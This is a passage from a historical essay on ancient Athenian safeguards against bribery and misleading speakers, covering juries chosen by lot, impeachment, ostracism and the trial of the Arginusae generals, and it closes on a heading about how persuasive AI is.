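With that many bribes, he has only an even chance of winning. With 30 per cent of jurors already on his side, he would need about 155 bribes to win 95 times out of 100 if he knew the panel, or about 2,000 if he had to bribe jurors from the whole pool.

The bottom row matters because some verdicts were very close. Hansen lists the general Cephisodotus, who escaped the death penalty by three votes, and the politician Aristophon, who was acquitted by two. Speakers may have misreported some counts, but in cases this close, ten bribes on a known panel could have changed the result.

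The extra cost in money was smaller than the table suggests. At a drachma each, or two days' jury pay, 1,710 bribes came to less than a third of a talent, which a rich man facing a ten-talent fine might have thought cheap. He could also promise to pay only the men who sat, as the groups of ten may have done. On average about 143 of his 1,710 would be on the jury, so he would spend no more than if he had known the panel in advance.

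A briber would have had to let more than 1,700 men know about a crime that carried the death penalty, and any one of them could have reported him. Because the ballot was secret, he also could not check whether a juror who took his money had voted as promised, so the draw and the secret ballot worked best together. If only 3,000 members of the pool ever came to court, and he knew who they were, he would need to bribe only about 860 of them.

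All this assumes that influencing each additional person takes money or carries risk. The draw multiplied the number of people a briber had to approach by about twelve, but it offers no protection when someone can reach twelve times as many people with almost no extra money or risk. If a rumour raised a litigant's support in the whole pool from 30 to 55 per cent, he would win almost every trial before a jury of 501, even if officials had drawn it honestly.

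In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates describes this problem at his trial in 399 BC. He says he is more afraid of his old accusers than of Anytus and the other prosecutors. The old accusers, one of them a comic poet, had been telling stories about him since many of the jurors were children. He could not call them as witnesses or cross-examine them, and any jury, however it was chosen, would have included people who had heard the stories. Software that could hold a separate conversation with every member of the jury pool would create the same problem.

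Choosing jurors by lot did not protect them from persuasive speeches in court either, since they all heard the speeches at once. The only protection came from giving the opponent equal speaking time, measured by a water clock.

### What was the lot for?

Scholars disagree about why the Athenians used the lot, partly because no ancient democrat left a clear statement of the reasons. The most familiar explanation is equality. Plato and Aristotle both treated the lot as the mark of democracy, because it gave every candidate the same chance. In the *Laws*, Plato contrasted this arithmetical equality with what he considered a truer kind, which gives more honour to people of greater merit. But neither man was a democrat, and Hansen has pointed out that the explanation based on democratic equality comes from critics of democracy.

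Hansen puts more weight on limiting the power of officials, as the British historian J. W. Headlam did in the nineteenth century. On this view, the Athenians wanted officials who were too ordinary and too temporary to compete with the Assembly. Headlam wrote of the lot that "mediocrity was its object". In a passage that appears in *Lanni and Vermeule* on the blog Equality by Lot, Adriaan Lanni and Adrian Vermeule agree that this was one purpose among several and call it a precaution. A reader of the blog raised the good objection that letting panels drawn by lot make the laws and overturn the Assembly's decrees is a strange way to keep the Assembly supreme. Headlam's explanation fits the Council and the magistrates well, but it does not explain the courts.

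Others emphasise corruption and faction. Caserta, Pluchino and colleagues, in *Why lot*, associate the emphasis on corruption with the political theorist Peter Stone, and follow Oliver Dowlen in seeing the lot as a way to stop any group from concentrating power. They point to the mixed tribes, one-year terms and limits on reappointment, which made lasting alliances harder to build. Their clearest evidence is from medieval Italy, where Parma adopted a lottery in 1233 explicitly to avoid quarrels, and Florence chose one after a debate in 1328 about how to get rid of factions. This shows that the lot can serve that purpose, but not that the Athenians adopted it for that reason.

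Hansen wrote that no reliable source clearly proves that choosing officials by lot began as a religious act. Demont replies that the practice was older than democracy and originally religious. In the *Iliad* the Greeks pray while they shake lots in a helmet to choose a champion. In 352/1, to settle a question about sacred land, democratic Athens sealed two opposite answers in a gold and a silver vase and asked the oracle at Delphi to choose between them. Officials also drew lots for magistracies in the sanctuary of Theseus. Hansen and Demont may both be right, since a custom can keep a religious atmosphere long after people have found other uses for it.

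For the courts, the best-supported answer is corruption. The *Constitution of the Athenians* gives reasons for many of the steps, and nearly all concern cheating. They were meant to stop the ticket-hanger from tampering with the draw, anyone from gathering jurors of his choice in one court, and magistrates from knowing in advance which court they would get. Some steps still look redundant. Dow could not see why the machines had five columns when ten would have been quicker, and the classicist Victor Bers has suggested that the long routine was partly a ritual.

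Modern supporters of the lot often value it as a way to represent a diverse population in a small group. Ernest Callenbach and Michael Phillips saw it this way when they proposed choosing legislators by lot, and this is the main argument for citizens' panels today. The Athenians probably did not think of it in that way. The mathematics of sampling is modern, and none of the ancient explanations above depends on a jury resembling the citizen body. The nearest thing to evidence that they did is Carawan's theory that officials assigned the section letters by deme, so that each row of five tickets included men from the city, the coast and the interior. That would have balanced the regions on every jury, but no ancient writer mentions such a plan.

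The juries were not a fair sample of the citizens. Jurors had to be at least thirty, and they had volunteered for the pool and then chosen to come that day. Jury pay stayed at three obols through the fourth century while a day's wage rose to at least three times that, so the work appealed mostly to people with few other ways to earn. Aristophanes portrays jurors as poor and old, which Lanni takes as evidence that citizens of different ages and classes did not volunteer equally, though not as an accurate census. Lanni also argues that the main attraction was the satisfaction of passing judgment on the rich and powerful, and jurors who enjoy that are not neutral when a rich man is on trial. But the pool also drew from outside the city, and the surviving tickets name more men from the coastal and inland demes than from the city itself.

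## Could a speaker be punished for misleading the people?

Drawing jurors by lot made them hard to bribe, but a dishonest speaker could still mislead them, or the Assembly, with a good speech. The Athenians tried to discourage this by making speakers answer for their advice. In *On the False Embassy* (translated in 1926), Demosthenes told a jury that nobody could do a greater wrong than to lie to a popular assembly. If a political system rests on speeches, he asked, "how can it be safely administered if the speeches are false?"

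### The curse and the law on false promises

The herald's curse on those who misled the people opened meetings of the Council as well as the Assembly. Nobody could bring a case under it, since punishment was up to the gods. The wording survives only in a parody by Aristophanes. When Demosthenes prosecuted Aeschines in 343 BC over the embassy to Philip, he had the clerk read the curse aloud to show that Aeschines was already accursed, and added that Aeschines must know the words because he had once been the clerk who dictated them to the herald. The jurors narrowly acquitted Aeschines. But Bajnok (2026), in *Curses in Aeschines' Against Ctesiphon*, argues that Aeschines' own use of the vocabulary of curses against Demosthenes in 330 was more than abuse.

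Demosthenes said in *Against Leptines* (translated in 1930) that anyone who deceived the people by false promises faced trial and, if convicted, death. He called the law ancient and respected. It covered promises to the Council and the courts as well as the Assembly. In the Greek text that Hansen quotes, the offence is to deceive by promising. The *Constitution of the Athenians* mentions men who had made the people a promise and not kept it, a wider description that would also cover a speaker who promised in good faith and failed.

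Demosthenes also used the law against deceiving the people to give jurors a reason to believe him. In 355/4 he asked a court to cancel Leptines' law on exemptions and offered a better one in its place. Leptines said the replacement would never pass. Demosthenes answered that he and his colleagues would guarantee to propose it, and reminded the jurors that breaking such a promise carried the death penalty.

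The earliest known prosecution for deceiving the people was in 489. Miltiades, the general who had beaten the Persians at Marathon, asked the Assembly for seventy ships and promised to make Athens rich, without saying where he would take them. He attacked the island of Paros, failed, and came home wounded. Xanthippus, the father of Pericles, prosecuted him and asked for the death penalty. The people fined him fifty talents instead, and he soon died of the wound. It is unclear whether he had deceived the Athenians or only lost. Kremmydas (2013), in *The Discourse of Deception and Characterization in Attic Oratory*, finds just one other known prosecution for deceiving the people, which followed the trial of the generals in 406.

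### Complaints and impeachment

That second instance was a preliminary complaint (*probole*) against several men, including Callixenus, who had proposed the decree that condemned the generals. A citizen brought such a complaint to the Assembly, which voted on it but imposed no penalty. If the vote went his way, he could take the case to a people's court, which decided on guilt and punishment. By the later fourth century, according to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, the Assembly dealt with unkept promises at the main meeting of the sixth period of the political year. At the same meeting it heard up to six complaints against professional accusers, three against citizens and three against resident foreigners, and voted on whether to hold an ostracism. Matthew Christ, in *Ostracism, Sycophancy, and Deception of the Demos* (1992), notes that this combination has puzzled scholars since the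 papyrus text of the *Constitution* was discovered.

Impeachment (*eisangelia*) was more dangerous for the accused, since a conviction usually meant death. Any citizen could start one in the Council or the Assembly. The Assembly tried some cases itself until about 355, when the courts took them over. Hyperides quotes the law in *For Euxenippus* (translated in 1954). It covered attempts to overthrow the democracy, the betrayal of cities, ships or troops, and any orator who took bribes to speak against the people's interests. Under the last clause, an accuser had to show both bad advice and a bribe, so an honest adviser whose plan ended in disaster had a defence.

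Hyperides used that clause in 343 to prosecute Philocrates. Three years earlier, the Assembly had adopted Philocrates' terms for peace with Philip. Hyperides copied Philocrates' decrees into the charge and wrote beside each that Philocrates had proposed it against the people's interests because he had taken bribes. Philocrates fled, and the court sentenced him to death in his absence. The decrees were on record under his name, so only the bribes were hard to prove.

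Demosthenes faced the same difficulty with Aeschines, who had told the Athenians that peace would bring them favours from Philip that never came. He told the jurors to forgive Aeschines if he had acted out of stupidity, but to execute him if he had taken money. He then argued that Aeschines could not have acted out of stupidity, but the jury acquitted him.

Lies were also hard to recognise when they were told. Aeschines said that ordinary liars kept their statements vague for fear of being caught, whereas Demosthenes swore oaths, gave dates for things that would never happen, and named people he had never seen. Aeschines also accused him of hiding a swindle in a decree "longer than the Iliad". Aeschines was a bitter enemy of Demosthenes, but he described a real problem, because listeners tend to trust exact details.

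Accusations of deception mostly came after the Assembly had voted. Kremmydas counts 219 words for deception in the court speeches that survive under Demosthenes' name and 28 in the Assembly speeches. The rate per chapter is nearly twice as high in court. In the Assembly speeches, the direct accusation that an opponent will try to deceive the audience is made against Philip, not an Athenian rival. Kremmydas suggests that etiquette in the Assembly discouraged personal attacks. The sample is mostly one man's work, but if it is typical, citizens heard the plainest warnings about a speaker when they sat on a jury, after they had taken his advice.

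### Fitness to speak

The Athenians also barred some men from speaking because of how they had lived. In *Against Timarchus*, a speech of about 346 BC, Aeschines lists those who had mistreated their parents, avoided military service or thrown away their shields, prostituted themselves, or squandered an inheritance. He said a man who had mismanaged his own household would also mismanage the city. According to *Against Androtion*, a speech Demosthenes wrote, the lawgiver excluded men of bad character to keep them from misleading the people.

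Any qualified citizen could challenge such a speaker to a scrutiny (*dokimasia*), and a people's court decided the case. The ban applied even to men no court had convicted. Wallace (1998), in *Unconvicted or Potential «Átimoi» in Ancient Athens*, points out that Timarchus and Androtion had both spoken in the Assembly for years before anyone took them to court over it. Timarchus had also held public offices.

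Aeschines challenged Timarchus while Timarchus and Demosthenes were preparing to prosecute him over the embassy. Aeschines won, and Timarchus lost his civic rights. Aeschines told the jury that "private enmities correct public abuses". The jurors did not have to find that Timarchus had ever given bad advice. People had long suspected politicians of using such charges to remove competitors. In Aristophanes' *Knights* (424 BC), a character based on Cleon boasts of having put a stop to male prostitutes, and his rival answers that he did so only because he feared they would become politicians.

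Other rules covered behaviour on the platform. Timarchus once threw off his cloak in the Assembly and, Aeschines said, "leaped about like a gymnast". The Athenians responded with a law requiring one tribe, chosen by lot, to keep order at each meeting, and Timarchus attacked that law in court. A text in the manuscripts sets fines of up to fifty drachmas for straying from the subject, speaking twice on it or abusing people, though its authenticity is doubtful.

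### Ostracism

Ostracism did not require an accusation. If the Assembly decided to hold an ostracism, the citizens met on a later day, and each handed in a piece of broken pottery with a name scratched on it. At least 6,000 had to take part, although one ancient account says that a single man needed 6,000 votes against him. The man with the most votes had to leave Athens for ten years but kept his property and citizenship. Lyttkens and colleagues note that there was no formal debate beforehand, so he had no chance to defend himself.

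The *Constitution of the Athenians* explains the law as a precaution, because Pisistratus had used his position as a popular leader and general to make himself tyrant. The first man ostracised, in 487, was his relative Hipparchus. Themistocles, who had led the Athenian fleet against Persia, was ostracised around 470. Historians usually blame a feud with a powerful family, the Alcmeonids. Archaeologists have found a dump of about 190 sherds with his name on them in only fourteen handwritings, which suggests an organised campaign. The article *For Themistocles of Phrearrhioi, on Account of Honour* draws attention to a different motive, honour, which one voter wrote on the sherd quoted in the title. An organised campaign does not rule this out, since its organisers still needed thousands of other people to agree with them.

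Özgüden (2025), in *Atina Demokrasisinde Siyasal Seçkinleri Kontrol Etme Yöntemleri*, argues that ostracism served its purpose against tyranny only in its first three years of use, and that rival leaders then used it against each other. The last case, between 417 and 415, fits that view. According to Plutarch, Nicias and Alcibiades both feared exile, so they combined their supporters to ostracise a third politician, Hyperbolus. The Athenians never ostracised anyone again, though in the 330s the Assembly still voted every year on whether to hold an ostracism.

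Lyttkens and colleagues see the suit against an illegal proposal as the replacement for ostracism. The suit targeted a particular decision rather than a man's influence, the accused could defend himself, and any number of people could face one in a year.

### What speakers got in return

Most citizens ran none of these risks. Anyone could speak, but a decree carried the name of the man who proposed it, and for a year he could face a fine or worse. According to Lyttkens and colleagues, the reasoning was that the people were never wrong, so a bad decision must have come from bad advice. Diodotus had objected in 427 BC that this let the voters escape responsibility. Hyperides thought it fair for orators to carry the risk because they had "both the honors and the profits of speaking", and said the Athenians would have been insane to expose ordinary men to it.

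Hansen estimates that no more than about twenty politicians were active at any one time. Holding them liable was practical partly because there were so few. Everyone knew who they were, and their proposals were on record.

### The costs

Political rivals brought many of the prosecutions. Headlam, quoted by Lyttkens and colleagues, called prosecution "the recognised way of injuring an opponent" in a city without party elections. Hyperides recalled that impeachments had once usually been for serious offences, and that five prominent men had fled rather than stand trial. By about 330, he complained, people were bringing impeachments over the price of hiring flute-girls.

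Hyperides defended Euxenippus, who was impeached over a dream. The Assembly had sent Euxenippus to sleep in a sanctuary to learn whether a piece of land belonged to the god. The politician Polyeuctus then proposed a decree about the land, and a court convicted him of making an illegal proposal and fined him twenty-five drachmas. Polyeuctus then impeached Euxenippus as a bribed orator. Hyperides was speaking for the defence, but if his account is accurate, the politician received only a small fine, while a private citizen who had done what the people asked could have been put to death.

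Others prosecuted for money or accepted money not to prosecute. The speaker of *Against Theocrines* called a witness to say that Theocrines had received 150 drachmas in connection with a decree for the people of Tenedos. A proposer could also benefit from a friendly accuser. Three men indicted Leptines but dropped out before trial, and Demosthenes suggested that Leptines had persuaded one to withdraw and planted another.

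Leaders also hid behind stand-ins who proposed decrees for them, and they could still argue for those decrees themselves. Demosthenes, in *Against Timocrates* (translated in 1935), called Timocrates a man who "drafts decrees and does political jobs for hire". Such descriptions come from opponents, but leaders had an obvious incentive to use stand-ins. The practice weakened the system, because the penalty fell on the proposer even when someone else had persuaded the people.

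It is harder to show that fear of prosecution softened speakers' advice. Diodotus warned of this, but Thucydides wrote the speech in which he did so. Demosthenes said in one of his prepared openings that deceivers tell an audience what it enjoys hearing, while a loyal citizen puts up with the jeers. He was describing fear of the crowd, which speakers would have felt even without the threat of prosecution.

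### Did the risk make advisers more careful?

Lyttkens and colleagues think that the threat of a suit must have made politicians consider their proposals more carefully, and probably prevented some bad ones. This is plausible, but it is an inference from incentives, since proposals that were never made left no record. Demosthenes told the jury in 343 that convicting Aeschines would improve the integrity of the city's statesmen, but he was the prosecutor and had an interest in saying so. Repeated trials did not always end a career. According to one ancient note, the politician Aristophon often stood trial and was never convicted. *Hyperides and Aristophon* (2021) points out that, according to another, Hyperides did get him convicted. Hyperides himself claimed only to have come within two votes, and described Aristophon as still very influential.

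The clearest sign that liability changed behaviour is that Demosthenes avoided making a formal proposal about money for the army in 349. The risk was real, since a court convicted Apollodorus for putting a similar question to the vote. Demosthenes' caution protected him but did not improve his advice to the Athenians, because he already thought the money should go to the army.

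## How well did the safeguards work?

In 406 BC the Athenians used nearly all of these safeguards in a single case and still executed six generals who had just won a battle. They adjourned a debate, sent the question to the Council, heard a citizen challenge the resulting motion as illegal, and voted twice. They later took action against the speakers who had misled them.

### The generals of Arginusae

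That summer an Athenian fleet under eight generals defeated the Spartans near the Arginusae islands, off Lesbos. The Spartans lost about seventy ships. The generals assigned 47 ships to pick up the men from twelve Athenian wrecks, and planned to take the rest of the fleet against the Spartan force at Mytilene. A storm stopped both operations, and many of the shipwrecked men drowned.

Most of what we know about the affair in Athens comes from Xenophon's *Hellenica*. Xenophon treats Theramenes, one of the captains told to carry out the rescue, as the villain. This may be unfair. Antony Andrewes, whom Carawan cites, concluded from the later historian Diodorus that the generals started the recriminations. But Theramenes had a motive, since five of the condemned men were connected with Alcibiades, whose circle was gaining influence while Theramenes was losing it.

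The Council jailed the generals and sent them to the Assembly, where Theramenes accused them and produced a letter in which they had blamed only the storm. The generals did not get the hearing that the law prescribed, so they answered briefly. They said that they had given the rescue to competent captains, including Theramenes, but that only the weather was to blame, and their pilots confirmed this. They were close to winning, and many citizens stood up to offer bail. But it was getting too dark to tell raised hands apart, so the Assembly put off the decision and told the Council to propose a way of trying them.

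The generals might well have gone free if the debate had started an hour earlier. A night's delay had cooled people's anger over Mytilene, but this delay included the Apaturia, a festival at which families gathered. According to Xenophon, Theramenes and his supporters arranged for a crowd of people in mourning clothes, with their hair cut short, to come to the next meeting and pretend to be relatives of the dead. Some may have been real relatives, who would have been in mourning anyway. Either way, the accusers used the time to organise while the generals were in prison.

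Xenophon says the same group bribed a councillor, Callixenus, to accuse the generals in the Council. The Council adopted his motion. It stated that the people had already heard both sides at the previous meeting, so they should now vote, tribe by tribe, on all the generals at once. Each tribe would have two urns, one for guilty and one for not guilty, and the penalty would be death and confiscation of property. Anyone standing nearby could have seen which urn a man used. Prior consideration failed here because the rule only required the Council to discuss a motion and didn't stop it from proposing to skip the trial.

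At the second meeting, a man said that he had survived by floating on a meal-tub and that the drowning men had asked him to report that the generals had abandoned them.

Euryptolemus, a relative of one of the generals, then joined with others to charge Callixenus with making an illegal proposal. Some people applauded, but most shouted that it was monstrous to stop the people from doing whatever they wished. Lyciscus moved that Euryptolemus and the others should be judged by the same vote as the generals unless they withdrew the charge, and they withdrew it. The sworn challenge was supposed to suspend a motion, but it depended on a volunteer, and nothing protected the volunteer from the crowd. Carawan points out that nobody is recorded as answering that the suit was meant to stop the people. If he is right that the Athenians did not yet see the suit that way, most of the audience would not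 have recognised the purpose for which Euryptolemus was using it.

The presiding officers were the last check. In 406 the whole standing committee of the Council still presided over the Assembly, and some of its members refused to put an illegal question to the vote. Callixenus threatened them with the same charge the generals faced, and the crowd shouted its support. All of them gave in except the philosopher Socrates. He said he would do nothing against the law, but the committee went ahead without him.

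Euryptolemus then made a speech that nearly succeeded. He asked for a separate trial for each man, with time for the accusers, the defence and the vote, rather than for mercy. He offered the Athenians a choice of two severe laws, under one of which the accused would plead in chains and, if convicted, be thrown into a pit. He asked the people what they feared, "that you are in such excessive haste", and warned them that regret was useless once they had killed someone. He also reminded them that they had given a full day's defence to Aristarchus, who had helped to overthrow the democracy in 411.

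When the Assembly chose between Euryptolemus's proposal and the Council's, it first voted for his. Then Menecles objected under oath, the Assembly voted again, and the Council's motion won. Xenophon does not explain the objection, and historians disagree about it. Hansen once took it as a sworn challenge to the legality of Euryptolemus's proposal. If so, the objection should have sent the matter to a court, and the officers ignored the rule. Others think Menecles was only disputing the result of the show of hands, which Carawan considers the most natural reading of the Greek. That would fit a close vote that officials judged by eye. On either reading, the second vote led to a worse decision than the first.

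The Assembly then condemned all eight generals. Two had stayed away from Athens, and the Athenians executed the other six, including Pericles, son of the famous statesman. A dialogue wrongly attributed to Plato suggests that the final vote took place a day later, apparently so that more cooperative officers could preside. If so, the regular replacement of officers, meant to prevent corruption, also let the accusers get past an honest officer by waiting.

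Not long afterwards the Athenians regretted what they had done. They voted for complaints against Callixenus and four others for deceiving the people, and made them provide sureties until their trial. All five escaped during civil disorder. Callixenus came back in 403, but everyone hated him, and he died of starvation.

It is hard to say which law the Athenians had broken. Carawan finds no general statute that guaranteed every citizen a trial before a court, and Euryptolemus could not quote one that expressly forbade Callixenus's procedure. The Athenians had also done something similar before. According to a speech by Antiphon, the city had executed all but one of a board of treasurers before evidence emerged that they were innocent. Carawan therefore thinks Euryptolemus was appealing to the city's customary way of trying people. The restored democracy ranked laws above decrees more clearly,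 which would have made Euryptolemus's case easier to argue but would not have protected him from Lyciscus.

### The coup of 411

The suit had already failed in a different way five years earlier, when the oligarchs persuaded the Assembly to remove it. After the defeat in Sicily in 413, the Athenians appointed ten elders to advise the city. Alcibiades, then in exile, promised that he could win Persian money for Athens if it became an oligarchy. His claim attracted men who already wanted an oligarchy, and they began to murder leading democrats. According to Carugati and Ober, the murders made citizens distrust each other and overestimate the number of conspirators.

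In 411 the Assembly enlarged the board of elders and authorised it to propose changes to the constitution. The board recommended suspending the suit against illegal proposals, with heavy penalties for anyone who tried to use it. The Assembly gave power to the Four Hundred only after this, at a meeting outside the city where rich citizens were overrepresented.

The order of events is good evidence that the oligarchs took the suit seriously. A single citizen's oath could have held up their proposals until a jury ruled on them. But the suit could last only as long as the Assembly was willing to keep it, and this Assembly was frightened and unrepresentative. Carawan adds that no source mentions anyone defending the suit as a protection for the constitution. People at the time seem to have seen it as an obstacle to reform.

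The board of elders was itself meant as a safeguard. Carawan observes that when the Athenians of this period wanted to restrain the people, they turned to small boards of overseers rather than to the initiative of ordinary citizens. The boards of 411 and 404 both began as committees to reform the constitution, and both led to oligarchies. Conspirators could use a small board of trusted men much more easily than a jury of 501.

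Resistance and military defeats, rather than any procedure, brought the democracy back. In 411 the rowers of the Athenian fleet at Samos refused to accept the Four Hundred and set up a democratic government of their own. The Four Hundred fell after they lost a naval battle and the island of Euboea. In 403 an army of exiles defeated the Thirty. Both oligarchies had also governed badly, which Carugati and Ober see as one reason so few people would defend them.

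### The restored democracy

The Athenians had begun to collect and revise their laws in 410. They stopped when they lost the war in 404, started again in 403, and finished in 399. The new rules for making laws required several bodies to agree. Carugati and Ober, following Canevaro's reconstruction, count four institutions and seven stages in the process. They argue that a proposer could hardly predict how each body would vote, so he could not plan how to manipulate them all.

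An early test came after Thrasybulus, who had been a captain at Arginusae, led the exiles against the Thirty. He proposed citizenship for everyone who had joined them at the port of Piraeus, including foreigners. The Assembly passed his decree, but he had not taken it through the Council first, and an opponent brought a suit against it. Carawan thinks the challenge came at once and the grant never took effect. The rules therefore held against one of the most popular men in Athens, soon after his victory, but they denied citizenship to foreigners who had risked their lives for the democracy. A rival proposal to restrict citizenship to men with property also failed.

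The democracy then lasted for about eighty years. Carugati and Ober think the earlier democracy had collapsed because people could not rely on the Assembly to keep its promises, and that the reforms corrected this. They consider the eighty years strong support for their explanation, because no group of Athenians overthrew the democracy even though many of the conditions of 411 remained. Athens lost a war against its own allies in 355 and was badly beaten by Macedon in 338. There were still rich men who disliked democracy, and Plato, Aristotle and Isocrates wrote their criticisms of it in these years.

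But the unreformed democracy had lasted even longer, about 97 years from 508 to 411, with the design flaw throughout. Carugati and Ober acknowledge that bad design alone cannot explain why the collapse took so long, and say that this kind of flaw shows only under great stress, such as a long war. If so, the reformed system also needed a comparable test, and it probably did not have one. No fourth-century defeat before 322 did as much damage as the loss of most of the navy in Sicily.

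Athens also changed in other ways around 403, and any of these changes could have made its politics calmer without new rules. It had lost its empire, so it no longer had the money for huge expeditions or faced the question of how to treat rebel subjects, which had led to the Mytilene decree. The citizen population was probably less than half its prewar size, and the poorer citizens who rowed the fleet had died in the greatest numbers. Athenians had lived under two oligarchies and knew what the alternative to democracy was like. The amnesty kept old enemies from prosecuting each other over the civil war.

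To separate these causes, a historian would want to compare Athens with a city that lost an empire and suffered two oligarchies but did not reform its laws. No such city has good enough records. Carugati and Ober describe Athens as by far the best-documented premodern democracy in a complex state, which is why scholars study it so much but have so little to compare it with.

A democracy can also survive while making bad decisions. Carugati and Ober leave out the end of the democracy in 322, which they regard as part of the rise of Macedon rather than an internal collapse. This is reasonable if the question is why democracies break down from within. But the Macedonians imposed their terms after Athens joined a revolt against them and lost, and the Assembly had voted for that war by the same quick procedure it used in the fifth century.

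### Precautions and their costs

The legal scholars Lanni and Vermeule (2013), in *Precautionary Constitutionalism in Ancient Athens*, explain the main institutions (the lot, the rotation of offices, the sharing of each office among colleagues, ostracism and the suit) as precautions against the worst political outcomes. A city that takes such precautions accepts that it will also miss some of the best outcomes. If it fills offices by lot, for example, it will rarely have an official who can make himself a tyrant, but it will also rarely have a brilliant one.

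Lanni and Vermeule think only some of the precautions worked. They think the lot, rotation and shared offices lasted because the people involved had good reason to keep them going. In their view, ostracism made tyranny and domination more likely, and the suit "collapsed into futility". Carugati and Ober also say the suit was futile, but only in the fifth century.

The last ostracism supports the judgement on that procedure, since it removed Hyperbolus and left his stronger rival Alcibiades in Athens, where he argued for the Sicilian expedition. The earlier ostracisms are harder to judge because nobody knows what the exiled men would have done if they had stayed.

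The judgement on the suit seems too harsh for the fourth century, when even Demosthenes was careful not to expose himself to it. A fairer criticism would be that the suit fell short of its admirers' claims, since it seldom affected decisions about war.

Vermeule's *Optimizing Constitutionalism* collects the arguments that American politicians and judges have made against such precautions, and most of those arguments apply to Athens.

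One argument is that a precaution may be futile, because the situation that makes it necessary can also give everyone a reason to ignore it. Alexander Hamilton, who defended the proposed US Constitution in the 1780s, made this argument against a ban on keeping an army in peacetime. Two American states had already needed troops to deal with uprisings, which he wrote showed "how unequal parchment provisions are to a struggle with public necessity". Hyperides used almost the same argument to defend his illegal decree after the defeat of 338. The Arginusae trial involved no such emergency. The officers who should have enforced the rule were afraid of the angry crowd.

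Another argument, which Vermeule calls jeopardy, is that a precaution against one danger can make a different danger worse. Preventing all abuse of power might leave a government unable to act, so the best amount of abuse is not always zero. The verdict against Apollodorus may be an example. If more money for the army would have helped to stop Philip, the jurors made the city less secure by upholding the rules on public money.

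A precaution can also increase the danger it is meant to prevent, which Vermeule calls perversity. Ostracism is one example, and the second vote in the Arginusae trial is another. The Athenians could vote again to correct a hasty decision, but in 406 they used a second vote to overturn a decision that would have slowed them down.

The remaining argument is that it may be better to correct mistakes after they happen. The Athenians often did this by suing to overturn decrees they had already passed and prosecuting the men who had advised them. This worked well enough for a crown or a grant of citizenship, which a court could take back. But it could not undo the execution of the six generals, as Euryptolemus had warned before the vote.

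Vermeule concludes that people who design a constitution should weigh all the risks together, including those that precautions create. Defenders of precaution reply that people in power have predictable biases, so a firm rule is safer than case-by-case judgement. Vermeule answers that there are biases on every side. The Athenians were too hasty in 406, but they could also be too slow. Demosthenes complained that their procedures made them slower than Philip, who could act as soon as he had decided.

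The theory of precaution explains the treatment of officials better than it explains the Assembly. If the Athenians had cared above all about avoiding the worst case, they would surely have made it harder to start a war than to change a law. They did the opposite, and they lost more men through one Assembly vote on Sicily than through anything a magistrate did.

### Was the suit more harmful than useful?

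According to Carawan, the French historian Paul Cloché thought in 1936 that the suit had done more harm than good to the democracy and to Athens, because rival politicians had used it to attack each other, contrary to its makers' intentions. Wolff set these rivalries aside as misuse and called the suit a bulwark of the constitution.

They disagreed partly because both assumed that the Athenians had created the suit to protect the constitution, and judged it by that purpose. Carawan complains that Cloché did not seriously investigate this assumption. If the jurors were also supposed to judge whether a decree was good policy, as Yunis argues, then a trial full of political argument was not a failure.

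People at the time also thought that standards had fallen. In 330 Aeschines told a jury that the courts had once convicted men for changing a single syllable of the law, but now ignored proposals that broke all the laws. He was trying to win a conviction, and speakers often praised the past.

The recorded cases give Cloché's verdict some support. It is hard to name a disaster that the suit prevented. The best candidate is the decree protecting the mercenary commander Charidemus, which a challenge suspended and which never took effect. The suit's harms include the overturning of the decree on money for the army and the years that Demosthenes waited for his crown. But the suit's main benefit was probably deterrence, which left no record, so Cloché's verdict reflects the harms more fully than the benefits.

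### Did the Athenians deliberate?

The safeguards were meant to give the Assembly a better chance to think before it voted. Historians disagree about what this thinking consisted of.

Canevaro argues that the Athenians tried to hold a real debate and reach a decision that nearly everyone could accept. He tests this on the Sicilian debate of 415 BC, in which speakers for and against the expedition answered each other over two meetings. In his view, such a debate made the decision legitimate, whether or not the policy was wise.

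This goes against the common view that Greek assemblies decided simply by majority vote. Canevaro (2018), in *Majority rule vs. consensus*, finds this assumption in three recent books that disagree about whether majority rule is better than consensus. The political scientist Melissa Schwartzberg and the historian Egon Flaig both defend majority rule as the only method that treats voters equally. Flaig adds that seeking consensus gives a stubborn minority a veto. The anthropologist David Graeber, who was active in the Occupy Wall Street protests, preferred consensus and thought that majority rule depended on force.

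Cammack (2020), in *Deliberation in Ancient Greek Assemblies*, extends the argument about silent juries to the Assembly, based on how Greek writers from Homer to Aristotle used the verb for deliberating. The verb can refer to a person thinking alone or to a conversation, but when it refers to an assembly, it nearly always describes an audience that listens to advice and then decides. On this view, citizens who never spoke still took part by judging the advice.

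Cammack's account fits most of the 6,000 people on the hill, since only a handful of them could speak. Canevaro's fits the amendments better, such as the one that changed the terms of the alliance with Sparta in 369, because the final text came from an exchange between the Council and a speaker.

The Sicilian debate is an awkward example for Canevaro, however, because what looked like agreement was partly fear of seeming unpatriotic. The same thing happened at Arginusae, where the crowd shouted down the objectors until only Socrates still objected. At Mytilene, the Athenians had the best debate on record but did not reach a consensus, since the show of hands was almost equal.

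The dispute affects which safeguards look important. If Cammack is right, the most valuable ones improved each listener's private judgement, including time before the vote, an equal hearing for both sides, and a secret ballot. If Canevaro is right, it mattered just as much that someone could safely stand up and object. The trial of the generals is evidence for both views. Euryptolemus's speech changed enough minds to win the first vote, but he had already had to withdraw the challenge that would have stopped the proceedings.

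### Successes, failures and costs

| Safeguard | A case where it held | A case where it failed | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior consideration by the Council | About 403, a challenge stopped Thrasybulus's citizenship decree, which had skipped the Council | In 406 the Council itself proposed a single vote on all the generals | Councillors could block unpopular ideas, such as peace with Sparta in the last winter of the war |
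| Debate over more than one meeting | In 433 the Athenians found a limited alliance with Corcyra at the second meeting | In 406 the accusers used the interval to gather mourners and win over a councillor | Athens reacted more slowly than a king like Philip |
| Second vote | In 427 it saved most of the people of Mytilene | In 406 it replaced separate trials with a single vote | Allies could not rely on a decision, and the losing side could keep trying |
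| Suit against an illegal proposal | In the 350s it stopped the decree protecting Charidemus | In 406 threats forced Euryptolemus to withdraw it, and in 411 the Assembly removed it | Rivals used it against each other, and Ctesiphon's proposal waited six years for a verdict |
| Selection by lot | No particular case is known, since a man who gave up trying to bribe a jury left no record | About 409 Anytus reportedly bribed a jury, before the daily draw existed | Officials were often inexperienced |
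| Ostracism | In 487 it removed Hipparchus, a relative of the former tyrant | Between 417 and 415 Nicias and Alcibiades used it against Hyperbolus | A man lost ten years at home without a chance to defend himself |
| Penalties for speakers | In 343 a court condemned Philocrates, who had proposed the peace with Philip | Callixenus escaped before his trial, and the generals were already dead | Politicians used stand-ins, and voters could blame their advisers for their own decisions |

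## How persuasive is AI, and under what conditions?

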